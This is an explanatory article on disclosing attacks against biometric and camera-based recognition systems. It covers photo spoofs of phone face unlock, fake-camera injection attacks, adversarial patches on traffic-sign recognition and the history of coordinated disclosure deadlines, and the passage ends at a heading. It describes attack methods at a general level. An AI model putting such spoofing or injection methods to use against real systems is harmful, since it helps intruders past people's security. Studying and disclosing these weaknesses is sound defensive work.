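# Disclosing attacks on deployed biometric and vision systems: notice, embargoes and publication

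## What is being disclosed when someone publishes an attack on a biometric or vision system?

Biometric systems recognise people by their bodies or behaviour. A phone unlocks with its owner's fingerprint, and a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport. Machine vision systems use cameras and trained software to recognise things, such as a stop sign ahead of a car. Academic researchers, hobbyists and consumer magazines have found ways to fool both kinds of system, sometimes with something as cheap as a sheet of paper. Disclosing such an attack can mean telling the company that makes the system, telling whoever runs it, publishing, or some mixture of these over weeks or years. Computer security has long-standing practices for disclosure, but they developed for software that a company can repair remotely, and a camera that mistakes a photograph for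 a face often can't be repaired that way.

### How a biometric system decides

During enrolment, a biometric system captures a sample, such as an image of a fingertip, extracts its distinctive features and stores them as a template, a mathematical description of the trait. When somebody later presents a finger, the system extracts features again and computes a score for how closely they resemble the template. *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), a report for investigators by Europol, the EU's police agency, describes two uses for this score. Verification compares one person with one template to check that they are who they claim to be. Identification searches a whole database and returns a list of likely candidates, as when police look for the owner of a fingermark from a crime scene.

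No two captures of the same finger are identical, because the skin may be damp, the finger may land at an angle, or the sensor may add noise. The designer therefore has to pick a threshold, the similarity score above which the system declares a match. Any threshold produces both false matches (or false accepts), which let in strangers, and false non-matches (or false rejects), which turn away the right person.

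Suppose a phone scores each attempt's resemblance to its owner from 0 to 100 and unlocks at 70 or above. One stranger in 10,000 can unlock it, and it rejects its owner on 5 tries in 100, or about twice a day for someone who unlocks it 40 times. Lowering the threshold to 60 might cut those rejections to one in 100, but perhaps one stranger in 1,000 could now get in. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other; reducing both takes a better sensor or better software.

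The rates at the first setting come from the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of NIST, the US standards agency, which requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The false match rate covers strangers who present their own finger, not someone who presents a copy of the owner's. This is one reason NIST accepts biometrics only in combination with a physical device. NIST separately recommends that fewer than 7% of copies and other fakes get through in testing. A system could meet both the false match and fake acceptance limits and still accept fakes nearly 700 times as often as it accepts strangers presenting their own fingers.

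Repetition makes this worse. NIST allows such a system up to ten failures in a row before it must start imposing delays. If each try were an independent 7% chance, an attacker would get in within ten tries about half the time. (Tries with the same fake are not really independent, since one that fails once will tend to fail again, so the true figure is probably lower. It is still nowhere near one in 10,000.)

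### Fakes, false feeds and disguises

Engineers draw a biometric system as a chain from the sensor through feature extraction and comparison to a decision. Europol reproduces a standard version of this diagram that marks eight points of attack, only one of which, in front of the sensor, is outside the machine. An attack there is called a presentation attack, or spoof. The attacker shows the sensor a photograph, a mask or a cast of someone's fingerprint, and the rest of the chain may then work as designed on the wrong input.

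Biometric traits are often easy to obtain. NIST states that they are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on what they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris. The defence therefore can't rest on secrecy. *Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud* (Schuckers, 2025) divides the system's task into checking whether the sample matches the stored reference and checking whether it came from a live person. Presentation attack detection (PAD), also called liveness detection, is the part that does the second check.

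PAD also makes errors in both directions. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, a trade-press report from March 2026, covers a US Department of Homeland Security test of 18 liveness detectors. Twelve were passive, meaning that the user has nothing special to do, and only one of the twelve kept accepted fakes within the test's limit. It accepted 1.7% of the attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. One active system, which needs the user's cooperation, accepted no fakes but rejected about 6% of real users. Even that result applies only to the fakes the testers used, so it doesn't show whether the system would detect a new kind of mask.

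An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the software behind it. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) explains that the best liveness detectors now easily spot a video playing on a screen in front of the camera, so attackers instead feed the video into the software through a fake camera, with little or no loss of picture quality. The usual target is a remote identity check, where a bank or government agency asks for a selfie from a device it does not control. For disclosure, this is a more familiar kind of flaw because an opening that lets in a fake camera is much like an ordinary software weakness. The people who build the system can at least narrow it in software, for example by checking that the images come from a known sensor, although that check would not stop someone from pressing a rubber finger on a genuine sensor.

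Other attackers, called identity concealers in the standard vocabulary that Europol uses, try to keep the system from finding their own records. People have cut, burned or surgically altered their fingertips to do this, and textured contact lenses can defeat iris recognition. Europol observes that evaluators mostly test for impostors, although concealment matters just as much for police work. Raising the match threshold makes impersonation harder but concealment easier, so calling a matcher "secure" doesn't mean much without specifying the kind of attacker.

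It is also hard to say where concealment becomes an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on an expert workshop convened by groups at Georgetown and Stanford, gives the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder. That person deliberately degrades the system's performance, but most people would call the behaviour normal.

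### Camera systems and physical adversarial attacks

In a modern vision system, a neural network, which is software that has learned from large numbers of example pictures, turns the grid of coloured dots from a camera into scores. For example, it might give a score of 0.93 that one region of the image contains a stop sign and 0.02 that it contains a speed limit. The system compares each score with a threshold, as a biometric system does, and treats anything above it as detected. Other software then follows the object from frame to frame and decides how to respond, such as by braking or showing the sign on the dashboard. The network's scores depend on statistical patterns it learned in training, which only partly match what a human driver looks at, so some changes to a scene that a driver would dismiss as dirt or graffiti can change the scores a lot.

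An adversarial attack exploits this deliberately. Early versions altered the pixels of a digital image, which required access to the data going into the model. Researchers then printed such images, photographed the prints and found that the effect survived, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) recounts. After that, an attacker needed only to put something in front of the camera. A physical adversarial attack changes real objects or light so that the system misreads the scene. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists patterns on clothing, textures projected onto traffic signs and patches disguised as stains on the road. Physical conditions interfere with all of these attacks, and *AdvScene* (2026) identifies viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing flaws and sensor noise as the central difficulty.

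Many published attacks target a research model that the researchers downloaded or trained themselves and could examine freely. A product in use is usually closed, but an outsider can build an attack pattern against a public stand-in and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the product's model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described its attack as the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) took the published attacks that had shown physical transfer and tested them on four commercial car models. Until then, it was unclear how well such results carried over from one car to another.

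The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 tested combinations of attack, stand-in model, sign type and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, including one whose original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%, so the published rates could be too low as well as too high.

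Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the fact that the system, once it has detected a sign, keeps it in memory until the car has passed it. If a patch fools the network half the time and the car gets five independent chances to read the sign, the patch has about a 3% chance of hiding the sign, because it must fool the network all five times. A patch meant to make the car detect a sign that isn't there has about a 97% chance of working, because it needs to fool the network only once. An attack on the same weakness in the network can therefore be nearly harmless or nearly certain to work, depending on the surrounding software and the attacker's goal.

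*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still leave the complete driving system's behaviour unchanged. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) argues that attacks on surveillance cameras should be judged by their effect on the whole chain of detection, tracking and sensing. A finder who has fooled only a downloaded network has learned something about a technique, but may not know which deployed products, if any, share the problem.

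### What the finder has, and what the finder must decide

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to break a security or safety property a system should have. A proof of concept is code, a video or a physical object that demonstrates that the attack works. A patch is an update that removes the weakness from products already in use. The vendor makes the product or a component of it, and the operator runs it. If a bank checks customers' selfies with another firm's face-matching software, the bank is the operator and the other firm is the vendor.

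The definition of a vulnerability is looser than it looks. Musser and colleagues take theirs from a standard guide to coordinated disclosure, and it counts design decisions as possible causes alongside coding mistakes, so a phone that its maker built without a depth sensor can qualify. Europol uses the word for a number, the success rate of an attack. Vendors may dispute that there is a weakness at all. Speight, the smartphone expert at the British consumer group Which?, reported in 2026 that a printed photo of the owner had fooled 133 of the 208 phones its labs had tested since October 2022. Motorola, one of the makers concerned, replied that its face unlock is mainly a convenience and that owners who want better protection should use a PIN, password or pattern. If the feature never promised security, it is debatable whether the photo breaks any security property. (Speight's answer is that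 a photo still gets a thief into the owner's messages and email.)

A finder can disclose several things separately: the fact that a particular product is open to attack, the conditions and success rate of the attack, the method for making the fake, and sometimes the fake itself, which may be a file that anyone can print. The finder then has three choices to make.

Someone who finds an attack has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before going public, and how much detail to release. The vendor may be able to change the product, but the operator may be the only one who can post a guard beside the gate or switch the feature off, and the people who rely on the system may want to know before either has acted. In software, finders often announce a deadline for going public when they first report the flaw. Wang and colleagues promised to publish their code and data but withheld the names of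 the four car brands. Speight named phone brands and had no reason to hide the method, which was to hold up a photograph.

Disclosure practices for software assume that a flaw is typically a discrete fault, such as a line of code that fails to check its input. The vendor corrects the line and sends out an update, and the attack stops working on every machine that installs it. The finder keeps quiet for a while to allow time for the fix. Musser and colleagues warn that the equivalent of a patch for a machine-learning system may require retraining the model at considerable expense, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible at all. Even a successful repair changes the system's error rate without bringing it to zero.

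Sometimes an attack works because the device lacks a piece of hardware. Most Android phones recognise faces with an ordinary flat camera, which Speight blames for their failure to tell a person from a picture. Apple's Face ID projects a pattern of dots to measure depth, and a software update can't add a dot projector to a phone. Software can still help, since recent Google Pixel phones resist photographs using a flat camera and machine learning, but this doesn't prove that a cheaper phone already in use could do the same. Vulnerable phones also remain on sale even though the attack is widely known. The Dutch consumers' association found that a photo unlocked 92 of 133 phones still on sale (69%), up from 43% three years earlier, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026).

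The attack costs only as much as printing a photograph, and it can be repeated. Victims cannot change the biometric trait as they would a stolen password, and Europol warns that biometric data taken from one system can help an attacker against another. An embargo, the period in which a finder keeps the details private, gives a vendor time to prepare a patch, but many of these phones may not be patchable. If so, the same photograph will keep unlocking them until their owners turn the feature off or buy another phone.

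## How do private notice and embargoes work in computer security?

The practice of telling the vendor before the public grew out of a long dispute between software companies and the people who found flaws in their products. Security technologist Bruce Schneier gives the researchers' side in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007). At first, researchers sent companies the details privately, and the companies ignored the reports or sometimes threatened to sue the researchers if they published. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed while withholding the details, but companies called these flaws "theoretical" and left them alone until somebody built an attack. Schneier says companies began to fix flaws routinely only after researchers started publishing the full details.

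Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, and companies hated it. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy", as Schneier recounted in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). Vendors and some researchers then promoted a compromise called "responsible disclosure", in which the finder reports privately, tells nobody else and publishes once the vendor has a patch. But full disclosure continued. In June 2010 a Google engineer, Tavis Ormandy, posted a Windows flaw and proof-of-concept code to the Full Disclosure mailing list four days after telling Microsoft, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Disclose Third Party Vulnerabilities*.

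### The case for publishing everything, and the replies

Schneier argues that keeping a flaw secret protects users only if attackers can't find it themselves and the vendor will spend money fixing it when the public doesn't know about it. He thinks both assumptions are false. Attackers are good at finding flaws. A flaw mostly hurts a product's users, so the vendor treats it as a publicity problem and fixes it when the publicity gets bad enough. Users also need the information to judge their own risk and decide what to buy.

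He doesn't object to giving the vendor a head start, but he argues that it works only because the vendor knows the finder can publish anyway. If finders gave up that threat, he would expect companies to go back to ignoring them.

The security engineer Marcus Ranum argued in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007) that a decade of disclosure had made security more expensive without making it better. He thought that the rate of new vulnerabilities had stayed constant and that disclosure mainly benefited firms that got free marketing and people who sold attacks. *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* (Rich, 2007) argued more narrowly that early publication helps attackers but not most defenders, because most users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves without the vendor's fix.

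Ranum's point about a constant rate of flaws doesn't really refute Schneier's argument, because companies could be producing as many flaws as ever and still be fixing them faster. But there was also little evidence that publicity improves products. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no good data that embarrassment pushes vendors to write more secure software, and some anecdotes suggesting that it doesn't. Whether Rich's objection holds depends on the flaw. Users can do little except wait when they learn of a hole deep inside Windows, but they can turn off face unlock the same day they learn that a photograph unlocks their phone.

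### Why the field now says "coordinated"

In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) from Google's security team complained that vendors invoked "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws with the same tools. The term also made anyone who published early look like the wrongdoer, even when leaving the flaw open was more dangerous. They proposed that finders set a deadline, with 60 days as a reasonable upper bound for a critical flaw in widely used software. After that, they thought, users were better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it.

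The same month, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped "responsible" as too subjective and proposed the term that the field now uses. The procedure hardly changed, and Mike Reavey, who directed the company's response centre, described the new policy as responsible disclosure "just renamed" in Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*. The one addition was that finder and vendor could publish details and protective advice before a patch existed if attackers were already using the flaw. Microsoft chose that trigger because outsiders can check whether attacks are happening but may never agree on whether a finder has behaved responsibly.

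Microsoft did not adopt Google's deadline and still expected finders to wait for the patch in ordinary cases. The term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" (CVD) now covers both approaches, so a vendor that promises to "follow CVD" hasn't said how long it thinks a finder should wait.

### From discovery to deployment

The standard description of the process is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), published by the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. In the guide's description, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps asking what they should do about it and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

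The four main roles are finder, vendor, deployer and coordinator. The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it to the vendor. The deployer, which is often the operator, has to install the fix or take another protective step. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, passes information between the others when they need help. One organisation may play several roles, as when a cloud company writes and runs its own software.

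Suppose a researcher discovers that a bank's identity check accepts video from a fake camera. The bank bought the face-matching software from another firm, so the firm is the vendor and the bank is the deployer. The case would then go roughly like this:

1. **Discovery.** The researcher establishes that the attack works and decides whether to report it at all. CERT/CC treats doing nothing as a real option, for example when the product has reached the end of its life.
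2. **Reporting.** The researcher sends the vendor a description that is good enough to reproduce the attack. If the firm has no contact address or doesn't answer, the researcher can go to a coordinator.
3. **Validation.** The vendor checks that the attack works and decides how urgent it is compared with the other reports in its queue.
4. **Fix.** The vendor writes and tests a patch, or works out some other protection, and the researcher confirms that it stops the attack.
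5. **Publication.** The researcher, the vendor or both publish an advisory that describes the flaw and what to do about it.
6. **Deployment.** The bank installs the new version. Until it does, its customers are exposed to a flaw that everyone can now read about.

The embargo runs from the report to publication, but it can end early. Someone may leak the details, which CERT/CC considers more likely the longer the embargo lasts and the more parties know. Someone else may discover the flaw independently. There may also be evidence that attackers are using the flaw, which is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

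Much of the fourth step is testing. Microsoft pointed out in 2010 that a patch which breaks something for even 1% of its customers harms millions of people, and that checking whether a patch disrupts other software can take longer than checking whether it closes the hole. Weeks can pass without a fix because the company is neglecting the flaw or because engineers are still testing the patch on many different machines. The finder usually can't tell which, so Microsoft promised regular status updates and target dates.

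Deployment can also involve more than one company. Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, distinguishes the ordinary patch gap, when users haven't yet installed an update, from an earlier "upstream" gap. In the upstream gap, the maker of a component has fixed it, but the companies that use it in their products haven't yet shipped the fix. In the bank's case, customers could still be exposed months after the matching firm finished its work.

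### What a CVE identifier does

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number that lets different people refer to the same flaw. It contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2021-34466. A vendor can put it in an advisory, and a deployer can search for it to see whether a machine still needs the patch. Some vendors, including Microsoft, issue identifiers for their own products. They can reserve one during the embargo and fill in the public record later.

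A flaw can have a CVE number without being serious or exploited. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports, using data from Google's threat intelligence group, that monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google observed attackers using only one in 431 of that year's vulnerabilities. The catalogue also misses flaws, because cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a number. If the bank's face check ran entirely on the vendor's servers, the vendor could repair it overnight without leaving a public record.

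### Why finders set deadlines

Google created Project Zero in 2014, and the team became known for giving every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google Project Zero (2019), a policy document last updated in July 2025, explains that Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. With a deadline, the vendor knows when the flaw will become public even if it does nothing.

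By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported vulnerabilities in time, and Project Zero had published the other 95 without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures, with no control group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of other people's, so they may treat a student's report less well. Even so, this is much better evidence than anybody had in 2007 for Schneier's view that the threat of publication works.

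Project Zero defends publishing flaws that are still unfixed at the deadline by arguing that each report typically describes only one flaw in a chain, so an attacker still has to do a lot of work to use it, and anyone capable of that work could find another route. It concedes that attackers prefer published flaws that need little further development. A printed photograph that unlocks a phone needs none, so this defence of deadlines is much weaker for attacks this easy on biometric systems.

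If a vendor says there is nothing to fix, Project Zero stops treating the report as a vulnerability and immediately publishes it as an ordinary bug, with its own assessment of the vendor's response. The embargo exists to give the vendor time to make a fix, so it isn't needed when the vendor has declined to make one.

Google's Project Zero has changed its 90-day disclosure rule several times. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* recalls that Google and Microsoft clashed publicly in 2015 after Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software before the patch was ready, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha". From February 2015, Project Zero gave vendors 14 more days if they were about to release a patch. In 2020 it tried waiting until day 90 to publish even if the vendor had patched much earlier, hoping that vendors would patch sooner to give users more time to update.

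Willis (2021) reported that this did not significantly change how fast vendors wrote patches. Project Zero therefore switched to "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it before the technical details were published. If a vendor missed the 90-day deadline, Project Zero published the details immediately. Willis expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022 and to keep reducing them, but 90+30 lasted until November 2026.

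In a smaller change in 2025, Project Zero began announcing the vendor, product and deadline within a week of each report, without describing the flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists, for example, a report on Apple's macOS dated 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. These announcements let companies that depend on a component prepare for a fix. Attackers learn little from them because they already assume that large software products have flaws.

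### The cuts of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would publish the details of a bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it had been fixed, with no extra month or grace period. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, the deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table shows when details would become public for a vendor that takes 20, 47 or 83 days to ship a fix.

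| Vendor ships the fix on | 90+30 rule (from 2021) | 90 days (from November 2026) | 60 days (from February 2027) | 30 days (from January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, 17 days before the fix |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, 23 days before the fix | Day 30, 53 days before the fix |

The first stage is actually gentler on a fast vendor, whose users get 70 days to update instead of 30. By 2028 the same vendor's users will have ten days, and any vendor that needs more than a month will see its flaw published unfixed. (Project Zero may still give hardware flaws longer, as it has on rare occasions.)

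Three days later the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models find software flaws in large numbers, shortened its own deadlines. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

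Both organisations think AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the embargo. How much a shorter embargo helps depends on how likely rediscovery is. If a flaw had a 1% chance of rediscovery each month, cutting the embargo from three months to one would lower the total risk from about 3% to 1%, which would hardly justify publishing a flaw before it is fixed. At 20% a month, the same cut would lower the total risk from about 49% to 20%.

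Nobody has a firm figure for how often different people independently find the same flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. Some of that growth could come from people sending more reports. The count also leaves out attackers, who wouldn't tell Google about a flaw they found. Rediscovery has very probably become more common, but the duplicates don't show whether the rate is nearer 1% a month or 20%.

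The other shared worry is how quickly attackers can work backwards from a patch. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the lines that changed point to the flaw. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* describes an Anthropic test in which a model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Project Zero now assumes that attackers need no time, so withholding the write-up after a patch mostly keeps information from defenders. Anthropic still generally waits 30 days after a patch before releasing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

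Google's threat data don't show whether keeping quiet about a flaw prevents attacks. Most of the recent growth in attacks seems to come from flaws that were already public, but attackers may be working from patches, announcements or demonstration code, and the finder's silence makes only the last two scarcer.

Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes Project Zero's view that it shouldn't, because severity changes how much a flaw hurts users but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives less serious flaws 15 more days and generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating when it differs from its own.

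Project Zero is right about the likelihood, but that doesn't settle how long the deadline should be. A severe flaw does more damage if attackers find it during the embargo, but also more damage if the finder publishes it unfixed, so severity is a reason for both a shorter and a longer deadline. The better argument for two deadlines is that they help a busy maintainer decide what to fix first. Vendors had told Project Zero that a harsh uniform deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. Project Zero replies that it reports only substantial flaws. That makes a single deadline more sensible for Google than for a finder who reports everything.

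### Can maintainers keep up?

Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero answered that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covers an analysis of Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to Anthropic's strongest models. By early November, the public ledger held 5,276 confirmed, unique flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217 of them and had received another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 of the project's reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities.

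The difference is most likely due to the volume and quality of reports. A volunteer can fix one well-documented bug from Google in a month, but can't work through a hundred reports of mixed quality, whatever the deadline. When Project Zero defended deadlines in the past, it also assumed that only a handful of flaws would become public before they were fixed. With thousands unfixed, a strict 30-day rule could give attackers a long list to choose from.

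Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It promises to agree on a pace with each project before sending large batches of reports, and to include a suggested patch where it can. When it announced the shorter deadlines, it also gave maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), published a year earlier, left disclosure timelines open-ended by default, on the grounds that AI would find more complex bugs that take longer to fix.

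### One embargo from start to finish

Windows Hello lets people log in to a Windows computer with a PIN, fingerprint or face. In March 2021, researchers at the security company CyberArk found a way past the face check, according to Vumetric's *Windows Hello Bypass Fools Biometrics Safeguards in PCs* (2021). The attacker needed physical access to the computer, an infrared image of the owner's face and a USB device that posed as a camera. The Record's *Windows Hello bypassed using infrared image* (2021) explains that Windows checked infrared input less thoroughly than ordinary colour video. This was an injection attack, and Microsoft could address the weakness with a software update.

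CIRCL's *CVE-2021-34466* (2021) shows that the CVE number for a Windows Hello flaw was reserved on 9 June, while the flaw was still secret. Microsoft released a fix in its monthly updates on 13 July. Its *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021) records no earlier public disclosure and no known attacks. The press described the attack that week, and the CVE record went public on 16 July. Black Hat's *Bypassing Windows Hello for Business and Pleasure* (2021) records that the researchers gave their full talk on 4 August, so users had 22 days after the fix to install it before the talk.

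Even if CyberArk reported the flaw on the last day of March, Microsoft took 104 days to fix it. That would have missed a 90-day deadline and only just fitted within Project Zero's grace period. Under a 30-day rule, the details would have come out by the end of April, more than ten weeks before the fix. The longer wait probably did little harm, because nobody was known to be using the attack and it requires special equipment and physical access to the victim's computer.

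CyberArk's Omer Tsarfati said in August that the patch had limited the attack but not fully prevented it, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric spoof of Windows Hello not really resolved*. Microsoft's *KB5005478* (2021) explained to administrators how to stop Windows Hello from accepting any external camera, and said that computers with its Enhanced Sign-in Security feature were already safe. An organisation that only installed the update may therefore still have had some exposure. Tsarfati also warned that the attack could work on any login system that accepts a plug-in camera as its biometric sensor, and a Windows update could not protect systems other than Windows.

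## What rules do biometrics testers and vendors follow among themselves?

CyberArk and Microsoft treated the Windows Hello bypass as a software flaw, with a CVE number and a patch. Makers of biometric sensors, by contrast, often learn about spoofs from a laboratory they have hired. The laboratory attacks the product with a collection of fakes, and the product passes if a low enough share get through. The vendor receives a report explaining how the laboratory made the fakes, and customers may see a certificate.

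Biometrics testers and vendors treat a successful spoof as an error, much like a false match, and accept that a good product can make a few. A fingerprint sensor that accepts ten fakes out of 150 can get a certificate, whereas a software company that received a working exploit would normally have something to fix.

Spoofs need their own error rate because the older match error rates do not account for deliberate attackers (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

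### How a laboratory measures spoof resistance

The usual method comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing presentation attack detection. ISO (2024) sorts fakes into "species". Fakes of one species share a production method and differ only in whose face or finger they copy, so two recipes for a gelatine finger make two species. The laboratory presents each species many times and works out an error rate:

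accepted share = fakes that the detector took for genuine ÷ fakes presented

It also measures how often the detector takes a real person for a fake. If the test covers the whole system, a fake counts as accepted only when it passes the liveness check and matches the enrolled person.

For an attacker of a given skill, ISO recommends quoting the rate for the species of fake most likely to work, because a sensible attacker would choose it. A low rate can still mislead if the system rejects nearly everybody. In ISO's example, one match threshold stops every fake but turns away 65% of genuine users, while a looser one turns away only 1% of them but lets in 41% of the fakes. Laboratories that test a whole system against impostors therefore also have to report the share of fakes accepted plus the share of genuine users rejected.

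The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, runs a certification programme based on this method. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), laboratories test 14 species of fake. Six are "Level A" fakes that a layman could make within a day, such as a printed photograph, and eight are "Level B" fakes that take up to a week and some skill, such as a paper mask. The laboratory enrols 15 volunteers, makes one fake of each species for each volunteer, and presents every fake ten times, for a total of 210 fakes and 2,100 presentations. With a limit of 7%, a product can accept at most 10 of each species' 150 presentations.

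Suppose a phone accepts paper masks in 10 of 150 attempts and videos on a tablet in 3 of 150, and rejects the other twelve species every time. Its worst rate for any species is 6.7%, so it passes. An advertisement that gave its overall rate instead, 13/2,100 or about 0.6%, would make the phone look much more secure.

The ten successes with paper masks could have come from ten volunteers' masks that each worked once, or from one volunteer's mask that worked all ten times. FIDO counts both results the same, although in the second case anyone with the mask can open that volunteer's phone every time.

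Now suppose somebody tries a silicone mask on the same phone, and it works 90 times out of 150. FIDO classes silicone masks as Level C, the hardest group, and doesn't require laboratories to test them. Nobody would have learned of this weakness from the earlier 2,100 presentations. ISO tells readers of test reports that a result provides no information about attacks the laboratory did not try. That is slightly too strong, since a sensor that measures depth will probably stop most flat pictures, including untested ones. But the 6.7% rate can't be applied to untested attacks, even with a margin of error, because the 14 species are not a random sample of all the fakes that people might invent.

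FIDO also requires the laboratory to send the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the fakes "well in advance of testing". Four of the eight Level B species (types of fake) must suit the product's particular technology, which makes the test harder, but a vendor could still prepare its detector for the specific fakes in the test.

### Certificates and their pass marks

Several schemes use tests of this kind, with different limits.

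| Scheme | Limit on accepted fakes |
|---|---|
| FIDO component certificate, lower levels | 15% of each species |
| FIDO component certificate, higher levels | 7% of each species |
| FIDO remote face check | 7% of each species and 4% overall |
| iBeta Level 2 (2022) | 1% |
| Android Class 3 | 7% |
| Android Class 2 | 20% |
| Common Criteria | No repeatable success by an attacker of the assumed skill |

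iBeta is a commercial laboratory that tests for FIDO and also sells its own tests against the ISO standard. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes a liveness test with five species, up to $300 of materials for each, and 750 presentations over six to eight weeks. The typical fakes were silicone, latex or resin masks and animated 3D faces. This test was therefore stricter than FIDO's in its limit and also used some fakes that FIDO leaves out.

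Vendors can overstate such a result. The face-recognition company FaceTec scored "100 percent spoof-proof" in iBeta's Level 2 test, according to ID Tech's *FaceTec* (2019). Zero successes in 750 independent tries would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for the same masks, and "spoof-proof" suggests a claim about all masks.

Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, is closer to the way hackers think. The evaluator first runs an ordinary test with a standard set of fakes. If the product passes, the evaluator tries to defeat it, using no more skill and time than an attacker is assumed to have for that certificate. ISO explains that the evaluator may build a "golden fake" that works reliably, in which case the product fails however well it did in the first test. The invented phone would probably fail this evaluation,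 because the paper mask worked ten times out of ten.

Common Criteria doesn't always require spoof detection, though. ISO reasons that a border gate under an officer's constant watch may not need it, while a cash machine that relies only on biometrics probably does. A draft module from the Biometrics iTC, a technical group that writes Common Criteria requirements for biometrics, lists spoof detection among the requirements that depend on what the vendor selects.

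Google sets the rules for Android phones. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* defines the spoof acceptance rate as the chance that a biometric accepts a previously recorded, known good sample. Class 3, the strongest, can release the cryptographic keys that banking and other apps use to confirm a login. Class 2 has a looser limit, and Class 1 is for convenience only. Phone makers need independent tests to establish the rate, according to Biometric Update. Critics quoted in its article *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* thought a class called "strong" should accept closer to 1% of fakes than 7%.

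These classes bear on the dispute over whether a phone that unlocks for a photograph has a vulnerability. A phone whose face unlock accepts more than a fifth of fakes can still go on sale in Class 1. Under Android's rules, it has a correctly labelled weak biometric, although few buyers will ever see the label.

Any of these spoof tests could miss an attack like CyberArk's. FIDO leaves injection attacks out of its spoof tests. For remote face checks, it requires the vendor to document its protections against injection attacks, and the laboratory checks only the documents.

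### When a certified product fails

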